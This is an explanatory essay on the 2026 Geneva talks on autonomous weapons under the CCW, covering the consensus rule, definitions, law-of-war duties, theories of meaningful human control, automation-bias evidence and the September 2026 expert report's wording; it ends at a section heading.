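# Meaningful human control and accountability in the November 2026 Geneva debate on autonomous weapons

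## The Geneva talks, the weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some navies already use such weapons to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether these weapons need rules of their own, chiefly in Geneva under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 the treaty's members met there and argued over whether to start negotiating binding rules. Much of the argument relied on two ideas. The first is that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, so that every attack remains a person's informed act. The second is that a machine cannot be held accountable for a wrongful killing.

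### The treaty and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. Its purpose, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, is to ban or restrict weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or that strike civilians indiscriminately. The bans and limits are in protocols, separate agreements annexed to the treaty, rather than in the main text. There are now five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after the fighting. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. The law professor Yves Sandoz approves of this design, which, he explains in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2010), allows states to add a protocol whenever technology produces a new weapon. They did so in 1995 for lasers built to blind,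 which no army had yet used in war. Many of the governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have a sixth protocol in mind.

Adopting a protocol is harder than proposing one. The procedure is in Article 8 of the treaty, which the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, reprinted in *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). Any party may propose a protocol. If a majority of the parties agrees, and that majority numbers at least eighteen, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to consider it. Article 8 then provides only that the conference "may agree" on a protocol and does not mention voting. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer back to Article 8. In practice the parties decide by consensus, meaning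 that a decision passes if no state objects, so one delegation can block the other 127. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, concludes that any deal was likely to rest on a low common denominator, since a text has to be weak enough for the least willing state to accept.

The veto covers procedure as well as substance. According to the United Nations record of their 2025 meeting, the parties to the mines protocol did not take up the adoption of their agenda or the confirmation of their rules of procedure because there was no consensus on either. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes a dispute over incendiary weapons that year in which Ireland complained that consensus was handing a veto to a small number of states. On autonomous weapons, the states best placed to use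 the veto also have the most to lose from a ban. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, finds that the great powers are reluctant to accept restrictions while they compete with each other in strategic technologies.

Sandoz gives the case for and against the consensus rule. A limit on a weapon does little good unless the states that own the weapon accept it, and a state that has joined a consensus should, in theory, be readier to ratify the result. But some states demanded large concessions before they would join a consensus, got them, and then never ratified the weakened text. Governments frustrated by this twice negotiated treaties elsewhere. About a hundred of them negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, adopted in 1997, and a similar group produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Some major powers stayed away from the mine negotiations, though Sandoz argues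 that the number of parties still gives that treaty authority. Throughout the talks on autonomous weapons, states have faced the same choice between a strict treaty that some of the main military powers may ignore and a looser one that they might sign.

The CCW's main meeting is the Review Conference, normally held every five years, which can amend the treaty, take up proposals for new protocols and give other bodies their tasks. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the expert group) does the preparatory drafting. Its members are government delegations, not independent specialists, although international organisations and campaign groups may attend. It meets for ten days a year and cannot make law. Its most recent mandate, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces, was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging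 its nature". The last four words were a compromise that let delegations work on what rules might contain while disagreeing about whether the rules would ever bind anyone. The group also had to adopt its report by consensus, so a reluctant state could object both in the group and at the Review Conference.

The parties first put the subject on their programme in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. The Review Conference of 2016 then created the expert group, which first met in November 2017 and by 2019 had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war continues to apply. After that the talks slowed. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2021 the group could not agree on conclusions or recommendations for that year's Review Conference. Under a new mandate in 2023, the group began work on a "rolling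 text", a draft revised from session to session, and in September 2026 it adopted a report with its own definition of the weapons and its own wording on the human role. On 21 November 2026 the seventh Review Conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for an organisation that campaigns for such rules, Løvold (2026) blames the conference's wording on objections from the two governments.

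### Weapons that select and attack

There is still no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress. A common description, given by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Diplomats call these steps the critical functions. Identifying means sorting what the sensors detect into categories, such as missiles, trucks or people. Selecting means choosing a particular object or person as the target, and engaging means using force against it.

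A weapon's other automatic functions don't affect whether it counts as autonomous. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands without a pilot is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and fires, while a gun bolted to a wall can be one. A person still has to switch an autonomous weapon on, and may choose the area, the hours of operation and the kind of target, but does not know which particular object it will strike, or exactly when. Four examples show which systems count as autonomous weapons.

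A warship's crew may have only a minute or so between detecting a missile that flies low over the sea and its impact. The crew therefore puts the ship's missile defence into an automatic mode in which the radar tracks whatever approaches, a computer compares its speed and course with preset limits, and a gun or interceptor fires at anything that fits. No person performs any of the three critical functions. Reuters counts anti-missile systems on warships among the fully autonomous weapons that some armed forces already use, and adds that such weapons are not known to have been used against people. Even opponents of autonomous killing tend not to object to these systems. Rohrbach (2026), who calls for binding rules in *Maschine am Abzug*, accepts that autonomy in low-risk settings such as missile defence can help protect civilians.

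A remotely piloted drone is less autonomous than it looks. Its pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away, but the pilot watches the video, decides that someone on the screen is a fighter, and releases the missile. If the data link fails, the aircraft can circle or fly home, but it cannot attack without the pilot.

The loitering munition, an armed drone that circles an area and then destroys itself by diving onto a target, is harder to classify. Suppose the operator marks an armoured vehicle on the screen and the enemy then jams the radio link. Software on board tracks the marked vehicle and steers the munition into it. A person chose the target, and the software only guided the munition there, as it does in many guided missiles after launch. Now suppose the jamming starts a few minutes earlier, before the operator has marked anything. The munition keeps circling, compares what its camera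 sees with stored images of armoured vehicles, and dives when something matches. Nobody selected that target, so the munition has acted as an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware may be identical. Militaries have a clear reason to want this capability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), autonomous weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may not work.

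The last kind, a decision-support system, is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the attack to people. Rohrbach's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that generated human targets in Gaza. Israeli personnel reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each target, and often checked only whether the person was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon on the definition used here, since a person still had to approve the target and others had to carry out the strike. One can accept that classification as correct and still be uneasy that a 20-second check counts as human selection under a definition based on who performs the critical functions.

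A common shorthand sorts weapons by where a person stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle from detecting something to firing at it. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person interrupts it. With a human *out of* the loop, a person can neither approve nor interrupt an attack. The drone pilot is in the loop, and so, formally, is the officer who approves a name from Lavender. The warship's crew is on the loop, provided somebody can reach the switch in time. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous, because it will attack if nobody intervenes. The labels describe a weapon in a given mode at a given moment, not a type of hardware. The loitering munition's operator, for example, begins in the loop but drops out of it when the link fails.

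A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The CCW's mines protocol defines a mine as a munition designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". Whoever lays the mine does not know who will step on it, and a pressure plate sets it off without any computing. One may doubt that a pressure plate "selects" anything, but the warship's system certainly selects targets, using only fixed rules about speed and course. AI lets a weapon use image recognition to look for a model of truck or a human figure, whereas older sensors could register only weight, heat or movement. Reuters reports that human rights groups worry that nobody can adequately predict or control what a weapon with AI will do. A system can also use AI without being an autonomous weapon, as Lavender did.

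### What the law of war already requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but their use falls under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in the Geneva debate. They bind attackers whatever weapon they use, and the mines protocol restates them unusually concisely for mines.

*Distinction* is the duty to attack only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects. Suppose a patrol sees a man in a field lift a long metal object to his shoulder. Before shooting, the patrol has to find out whether he is a farmer with an irrigation pipe or is holding a rocket launcher, which would probably make him a lawful target. When there is doubt about a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, the mines protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not being used to support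 the enemy. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly injured to fight, and Reuters mentions the fear that an AI-driven weapon would fail to recognise them.

*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that the attacker may expect to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A mortar crew on the roof of an apartment block is a military target, but if forty families are inside, a bomb that brings down the whole block to silence one mortar would almost certainly be unlawful. The same bomb would raise no such problem if the mortar were in an empty quarry. No formula converts lives into military advantage, and the advantage changes by the hour. The mortar matters more, for example, if it is about to fire on a column of retreating troops. Somebody therefore has to know what the attack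 is for in order to judge whether it is proportionate.

*Precautions* are the steps that an attacker must take, before and during an attack, to spare civilians. The law requires feasible precautions, which the mines protocol defines as those that are practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge that carries supply trucks by night and market traffic by day. If waiting until dark has no disadvantage, the commander must wait. If a bus then drives onto the bridge as the aircraft approaches, the pilot must break off the attack if that is still possible. This last step is difficult with an autonomous weapon launched an hour earlier, because only the weapon itself could detect the bus.

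The governments in Geneva do not dispute that these duties apply. The expert group concluded at its first session in 2017 that the law of war applies fully to all weapon systems, including any future autonomous ones. In 2019 it added that a state must not use any such weapon that cannot be used in accordance with that law. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of the law of war, also requires states to check new weapons before fielding them. However, each state judges its own weapons and no recognised authority can overrule it, a weakness Sandoz noted long before the present debate.

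Governments disagree about whether all this is enough. Some in the expert group have wanted a binding treaty, others have wanted a political declaration or a compilation of existing law and good practice, and others have held that the law of war is already clear enough and needs no addition. Nearly all of them assume that the duties fall on people. The chair's 2021 summary listed, among the points on which delegations might agree, that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". A weapon may fail to tell a pipe from a rocket launcher, but the duty to tell them apart belongs to whoever sent it. That person may have made every judgement the law demands before the man in the field came into view.

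## What makes human control meaningful

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The British campaign group Article 36 replied a month later in a policy paper, *Killer Robots* (2013). The group pointed to a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal requirements.

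The minister and the ministry could both be right, because somebody always switches an autonomous weapon on and sets some limits to its mission. If that were enough for human control, every autonomous weapon would be under human control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out this interpretation, and wrote that setting the parameters of a mission was "clearly not sufficient". In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control also had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". By this standard, control is not meaningful if the person acts too early to know what the weapon will hit, or acts at the last moment without knowing why.

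The original phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but people soon dropped the last three words. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned about this in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Without those words, some readers took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over their critical functions. A navy can control a weapon system thoroughly, by testing it, guarding it and writing rules for its use, while nobody controls the particular attack that sinks a fishing boat. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects.

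Campaigners have also used the phrase to define the weapons. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. By that definition, a fully autonomous weapon cannot be under such control. The definition used here does not mention control, so whether a weapon is under meaningful human control is an open question, and the answer may differ from one use to the next.

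### The usual conditions

Article 36 named three requirements: the people planning an attack need adequate information, a person must start the attack by a positive action, and those people must be accountable for the outcome. Later writers split these requirements and added others. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) bases its version on a study of 28 air defence systems. Most lists can now be reduced to six conditions.

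The operator must *understand the weapon*, including what it tends to get wrong. Bode and Watts give the example of air defence systems that misclassify aircraft. Operators who know about such a weakness can tell when to doubt a result, which they can't learn from being taught only which buttons to press.

*Knowledge of the target and its surroundings* is separate from knowledge of the weapon, since a person can fully understand a munition without knowing anything about the village below it. Article 36 asked that people know the context of the target area, why a specific object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, all of which are needed to judge proportionality.

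*Predictability* concerns the weapon more than the operator. An operator can understand perfectly how a weapon works and still be unable to predict what it will do. Lord Astor's promise followed an admission that the results of fully autonomous systems "might not be fully predictable at a very detailed level", which makes it hard to see what the promised control would consist of.

*Limits on time and area* stop the operator's knowledge from going out of date. An officer may know what is in one bay for the next ten minutes, but not what will be along a whole coast by the afternoon. According to Article 36, people who defend the lawfulness of existing ship-mounted anti-missile systems argue that the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where and for how long the system operates.

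The *ability to intervene* covers unforeseen events, such as the bus driving onto the bridge. Bode and Watts want operators to be able to abort an attack and to scrutinise the machine's targeting instead of over-trusting it. A stop button is of little use to an operator who has no time to press it or cannot tell that they should.

The last condition, *a person who answers for the result*, affects what the weapon hits only indirectly, by giving that person a strong motive to make sure the other five are met. It also gives victims somebody to hold to account. Whether anyone can fairly answer for what a machine did is a separate dispute, about what philosophers call the responsibility gap.

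The conditions can partly substitute for each other. If the area is small and empty enough, the operator can do without a stop button, and a reliable data link can make up for a larger area. However, listing the conditions does not establish how much of one makes up for a lack of another. Bode and Watts think that the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use is decisive, and that care taken during research and development cannot replace it. Others would give more weight to design. Settling this disagreement requires an account of what the conditions are for.

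### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven argued that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. They tried to supply one by adapting an idea from the philosophy of free will. Some philosophers in that field hold that a person can control an action even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as the action came from a process that responds to reasons and belongs to the person. They call this guidance control. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven extended the idea to actions that a person carries out through a machine, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

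Under the *tracking* condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One can test this by changing the facts. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a convoy because it carries ammunition to the front, but then ambulances join the convoy or the drivers stop and surrender. The commander now has a reason to hold fire. If the system would also hold fire, because either its software or an operator detects the change, it tracks the commander's reasons. If it would attack anyway, the commander does not control it in the relevant sense, even if the facts never change and it hits the intended trucks.

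The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must have been in a position to understand what the system could do and to see that others could rightly blame them for its effects, so merely naming someone on a form is not enough. Similarly, when a drunk driver can no longer steer at the moment of a crash, we trace the crash back to the driver's earlier decision to drink and then drive.

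A system could meet the tracking condition with no human in the loop if it reliably held fire whenever its commander would have wanted it to. Many campaigners disagree with the account on this point. Article 36 argued that the rules on distinction and proportionality demand moral agency from human beings, who could also choose to break them. On that view, a machine that always reached the commander's answer would still not be *applying* the rules. The disagreement would matter a great deal if somebody showed that a weapon could track reasons of this kind in a crowded town. Nobody has, so present weapons can be judged without settling it.

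A more practical difficulty is whose reasons count. The engineer who sets a detection threshold may want few missed targets, while the commander wants to keep the support of the local population and the operator wants to survive. The account refers to the *relevant* moral reasons, so applying it depends heavily on which of these reasons are relevant.

### Three hard cases

In the first example, an officer approves every strike that a targeting program proposes, with a few seconds for each. The officer doesn't know why the program proposed a target or what is around it, and has no time to find out. If the target were a baker instead of a fighter, the officer would approve the strike too, so the tracking condition fails. Formally there is still a human in the loop, and several of the six conditions seem to hold, because the officer starts each attack by a positive action, can refuse, and can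 be called to account afterwards. The tracing condition is closer to being met, although the person responsible may be whoever decided that a few seconds were enough, rather than the officer.

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attack on bases in Iraq a few hours earlier. Bode and Watts report that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors to request authorisation. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the launcher was probably in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that automatic classification would be unlikely to confuse them. If they are right, a person decided to fire,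 even though the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor were all reasons not to.

The second case is a ship's captain who expects a missile attack in an empty stretch of sea and authorises the ship's defences in advance to fire for the next hour without anyone approving individual shots. The captain knows the system and the surrounding waters, including that nothing civilian nearby moves fast enough to fall within the preset limits. Somebody can also switch the system off. The captain wants to shoot down anything that comes at the ship that fast, and the system does so. Tracking and tracing therefore both hold for this use of the system. But if the same captain leaves it in the same mode in a busy strait under an air route, many more facts would give a reason to hold fire, and the system may respond to none of them.

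Article 36's requirement of a positive action is hard to apply to the ship's defences. If switching them on counts as the action that starts the attack, then so does launching any autonomous weapon, and the requirement excludes nothing. If it doesn't count, the defences fail the test, which hardly anybody wants. The sensible reading is probably that an early action can count when the person who takes it already knows enough about the attacks that will follow. But then the test depends on what that person knows, and requiring an action adds nothing to it.

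Suppose an officer launches a munition at dawn to search several hundred square kilometres for armoured vehicles until noon. The officer may have trained on the munition for years and be willing to answer for the result, which would easily satisfy tracing but not tracking, because the munition responds only to the shape of a vehicle. By mid-morning an armoured vehicle may be standing in a market street, or its crew may be climbing out with their hands up. Even if the image matching is very reliable, nobody can predict what will be next to the vehicle when the munition finds a match. A data link would improve control while it lasted, provided somebody was watching, and so would a smaller search area or a shorter flight. With both the smaller area and the shorter flight, over an empty desert, the munition starts to resemble the ship's defences. We can use the conditions to judge which changes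 improve control, but not to set the number of hours or square kilometres at which it becomes meaningful.

All three cases can satisfy the tracing condition, so someone who wants only a person to blame could accept all of them, provided that the person to whom the outcome is traced understood the system. The cases differ in whether the facts on the ground can still change the outcome, and the case with the most human approvals does badly on this criterion.

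### Do people check the machine?

Every proposal that includes a human operator assumes that an operator with enough time and information will use them. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. They call the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants *automation bias*. A person with this bias may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or may act on its wrong advice. The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement.

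The best-documented military example is the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its history in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The designers took automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, so the Army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage the engagement, and the Army came to trust automatic mode after the Patriot used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

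On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the system's electronic query, which is supposed to tell friend from foe, and the Patriot crew fired. Commanders then ordered launchers to standby so that somebody would take a second look before any further shot. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries below were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. They made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units in that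 phase of the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011).

Hawley blames over-trust, short training built on rote drills, and a job that people do badly. He quotes the general who asked for his help, who described an operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer who gave the order on 2 April. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

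Other explanations put less weight on the crews. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces four cases, including the Patriot losses, to how the military buys and develops software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force which found that Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. With so many friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, misclassifications, even if rare, will tend to involve friendly aircraft. The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds no single cause for the loss of the Tornado.

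These accounts are compatible, and two accidents cannot show how often crews fail to catch a machine's error, or whether semi-automatic mode would have prevented these two. Still, the accidents are evidence against relying on a human veto alone. The crews could have stopped both engagements, but the system gave them few opportunities to intervene and their training gave them little reason to.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, after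 giving a first answer, they received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

Participants changed their answers about 23 percent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated likelihood of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

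That may be right, but a changed answer is a poor measure of bias, because it includes people who were wrong and sensibly took good advice. The participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would have averaged 2.5. They were also members of the public answering a survey, with nobody's life at stake.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), addresses some of these problems. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where they could have checked the advice against the picture. The cadets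 did so in 3.9 percent of the trials counted (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). A model that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

This is encouraging evidence that training can make human control real, but it is limited. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and took the test three years after the civilians. The design could not detect the other form of automation bias, failing to act when the machine raises no alarm, which matters most for someone supervising an automatic weapon. Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as algorithm aversion. But their trial totals roughly equal the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably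 includes many people who were already right and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. In the experiment, this note had no connection with whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be outside the laboratory. The cadets had to rely on somebody else's assurance about the machine, as a real officer would, so their control was only as good as that assurance. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, improving a targeting system will tend to make the human check on it worse.

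Deferring less to the machine is not always better. Having a human make the final judgement did not protect the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, which the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. Ding counts it among his cases of flawed software development.

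Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) explains how Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, appears to work. The software learns from surveillance data about people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group, then scores other residents of Gaza by how closely they resemble those suspects. Being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones may raise the score. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person becomes a target.

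The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 that relied on unnamed intelligence officers. One of them, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), said that personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the software. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites two more figures from the same reporting, 37,000 potential targets and a known error rate of 10 percent. If both are right, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The reported check on the target's sex would have caught only the women among them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour working days.

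Much of this is in dispute. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Israeli military responded that its rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were likely incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and tiredness could explain the reported hurried checks.

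So Lavender is weak evidence that people cannot check machines. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders who set the threshold had control and used it to accept a certain rate of error. A person can have meaningful control over an attack and still order one that is reckless or unlawful. Meaningful human control is a minimum standard for human involvement, and is not enough by itself to prevent civilian deaths.

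### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Critics of the phrase say it cannot bind anybody, because every government will find that its own weapons comply. Sympathetic governments also saw the problem. Article 36's *UK government* records that, ahead of the expert group's first meeting in 2017, Britain called working definitions of the weapons and of "human control" an "essential first step". The three cases above show that a list of conditions and a philosophical theory still leave much unsettled. For example, two reasonable officers could agree on every fact about the munition but disagree about whether four hours was too long.

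The critics' best evidence comes from the Patriot. Hawley writes that for roughly twenty years American air defence systems operated under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, it had little effect on how engineers designed the systems or how crews used them. Officials confidently declared that they met it, even when this meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. It is hard to see why a requirement of "meaningful" control would work better if the same people still judge their own compliance.

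Defenders of the phrase can reply that the law of war already contains many terms this imprecise. It requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" civilian harm, but no treaty specifies how many minutes of surveillance are feasible or how many deaths are excessive. The group Article 36 argued in 2013 that nobody can say where the tipping point lies in proportionality, so somebody has to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue over those judgements. The group saw this openness as a reason to keep humans in charge, because somebody has to interpret a rule that has no fixed answer and defend that interpretation.

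The reply rebuts the claim that vague words can never be law, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how a standard of control would develop. Decades of military manuals, investigations and trials have clarified what "feasible" and "excessive" mean, and those words apply to an attack that somebody can examine afterwards. A standard of control must also guide the engineer who decides, years before any attack, how many chances to intervene an operator will have. The weapon might be in service in forty countries before a court looked at the first case.

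An obvious remedy is to write the conditions into the rule. Bode and Watts want a treaty to require a functional understanding of the weapon, a sufficient understanding of the situation and the capacity to scrutinise the machine's targeting, as hard limits on what states may build. A research paper for the German parliament, which became public during the November 2026 talks, also breaks human control down into five criteria. The expert group had settled on a different formula in September, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Greater precision can create problems, though. A rule that gave operators at least two minutes to consider every target would stop the officer from approving strikes in seconds, but it would also outlaw the ship's defences, which have about one minute to work. If drafters exempted defences against missiles, they would have to decide whether the exemption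 covered the Patriot crews of 2003, who believed they were shooting at missiles.

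## How the September 2026 expert report words the human role

The expert group (abbreviated by the UN as GGE on LAWS) spent three years on this drafting problem. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the rolling text in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial drafts between November 2024 and September 2025. Another, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), followed on 18 December. In July 2026 the Chair turned the text into a draft final report. By then, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026), over seventy states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements in it.

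The last session began on 31 August. On its final day, Friday 4 September, the Chair stopped the clock and called delegations back for 7:30 p.m. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that they reached agreement early on Saturday, though officially the group adopted its report on Friday. The United Nations issued the report dated 14 September.

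The non-binding report sets out elements that an instrument might contain. It recommends that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work continues. The Chair summarised both recommendations a week later in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. For most of the three years, the drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted report uses "control and human judgment" instead, and delegations spent much of the final week arguing about the difference.

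### Which weapons the definition covers

A narrow definition would weaken every other clause, because those clauses apply only to weapons that meet it. The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a system still counts if a person has set its target parameters, or if a particular use of it kills nobody.

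On the last Monday the Chair suggested describing the components as ones that "operate together to identify, select, and engage", which removed the word "can". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the next day's debate, shows Israel welcoming the change because "to" ties the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. Britain, Norway, Canada and others wanted "can" back. With "to", a government could argue that a weapon built mainly for another purpose is not an autonomous weapon, even if it has a mode that picks its own targets.

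The supporters of "can" won this argument. Before the final adjournment, the Chair read an agreed understanding into the record, and a United Nations transcript preserves it. The definition now depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a Patriot battery that can fire by itself seems to fall within the definition even while its crew authorises every launch.

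Several delegations also wanted the definition to cover only systems that engage a target "with lethal force". Belgium objected that this might exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons, and Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise. The Chair's recorded understanding limits what "lethal" could exclude, because the test of capability also applies to how a system engages a target. A munition that can kill therefore counts even on a mission where it only wrecks a radar, but a weapon that could never kill anybody is harder to include.

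A new exclusion, which probably matters more, takes a system outside the definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Norway understood one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate to be a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road to be a specific group. Three named fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, and neither would "enemy vehicles" in general. The Chair similarly understands that a particular formation identified by the personnel is a specific group, but a category within which the system decides what to attack is not.

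This agrees with the ordinary distinction between a guided missile and an autonomous weapon, but circumstances can change between the choice of target and the strike. Suppose an operator marks a convoy on an open road, and the munition reaches it an hour later outside a hospital. Brazil and Norway thought choosing the target should not be enough to exclude the weapon, and the operator should also have settled the circumstances of the engagement. Israel replied that the human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China pointed out that armies have had weapons that wait for a trigger since the First World War, and that their users never know the exact moment of engagement, so a test based on that moment would cover many weapons that nobody calls autonomous. Singapore suggested that personnel should only have to take the *anticipated* circumstances into account. If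 choosing the convoy is enough, none of the report's clauses on control apply to the strike outside the hospital, although the law of war still does.

### What the report forbids and what it dropped

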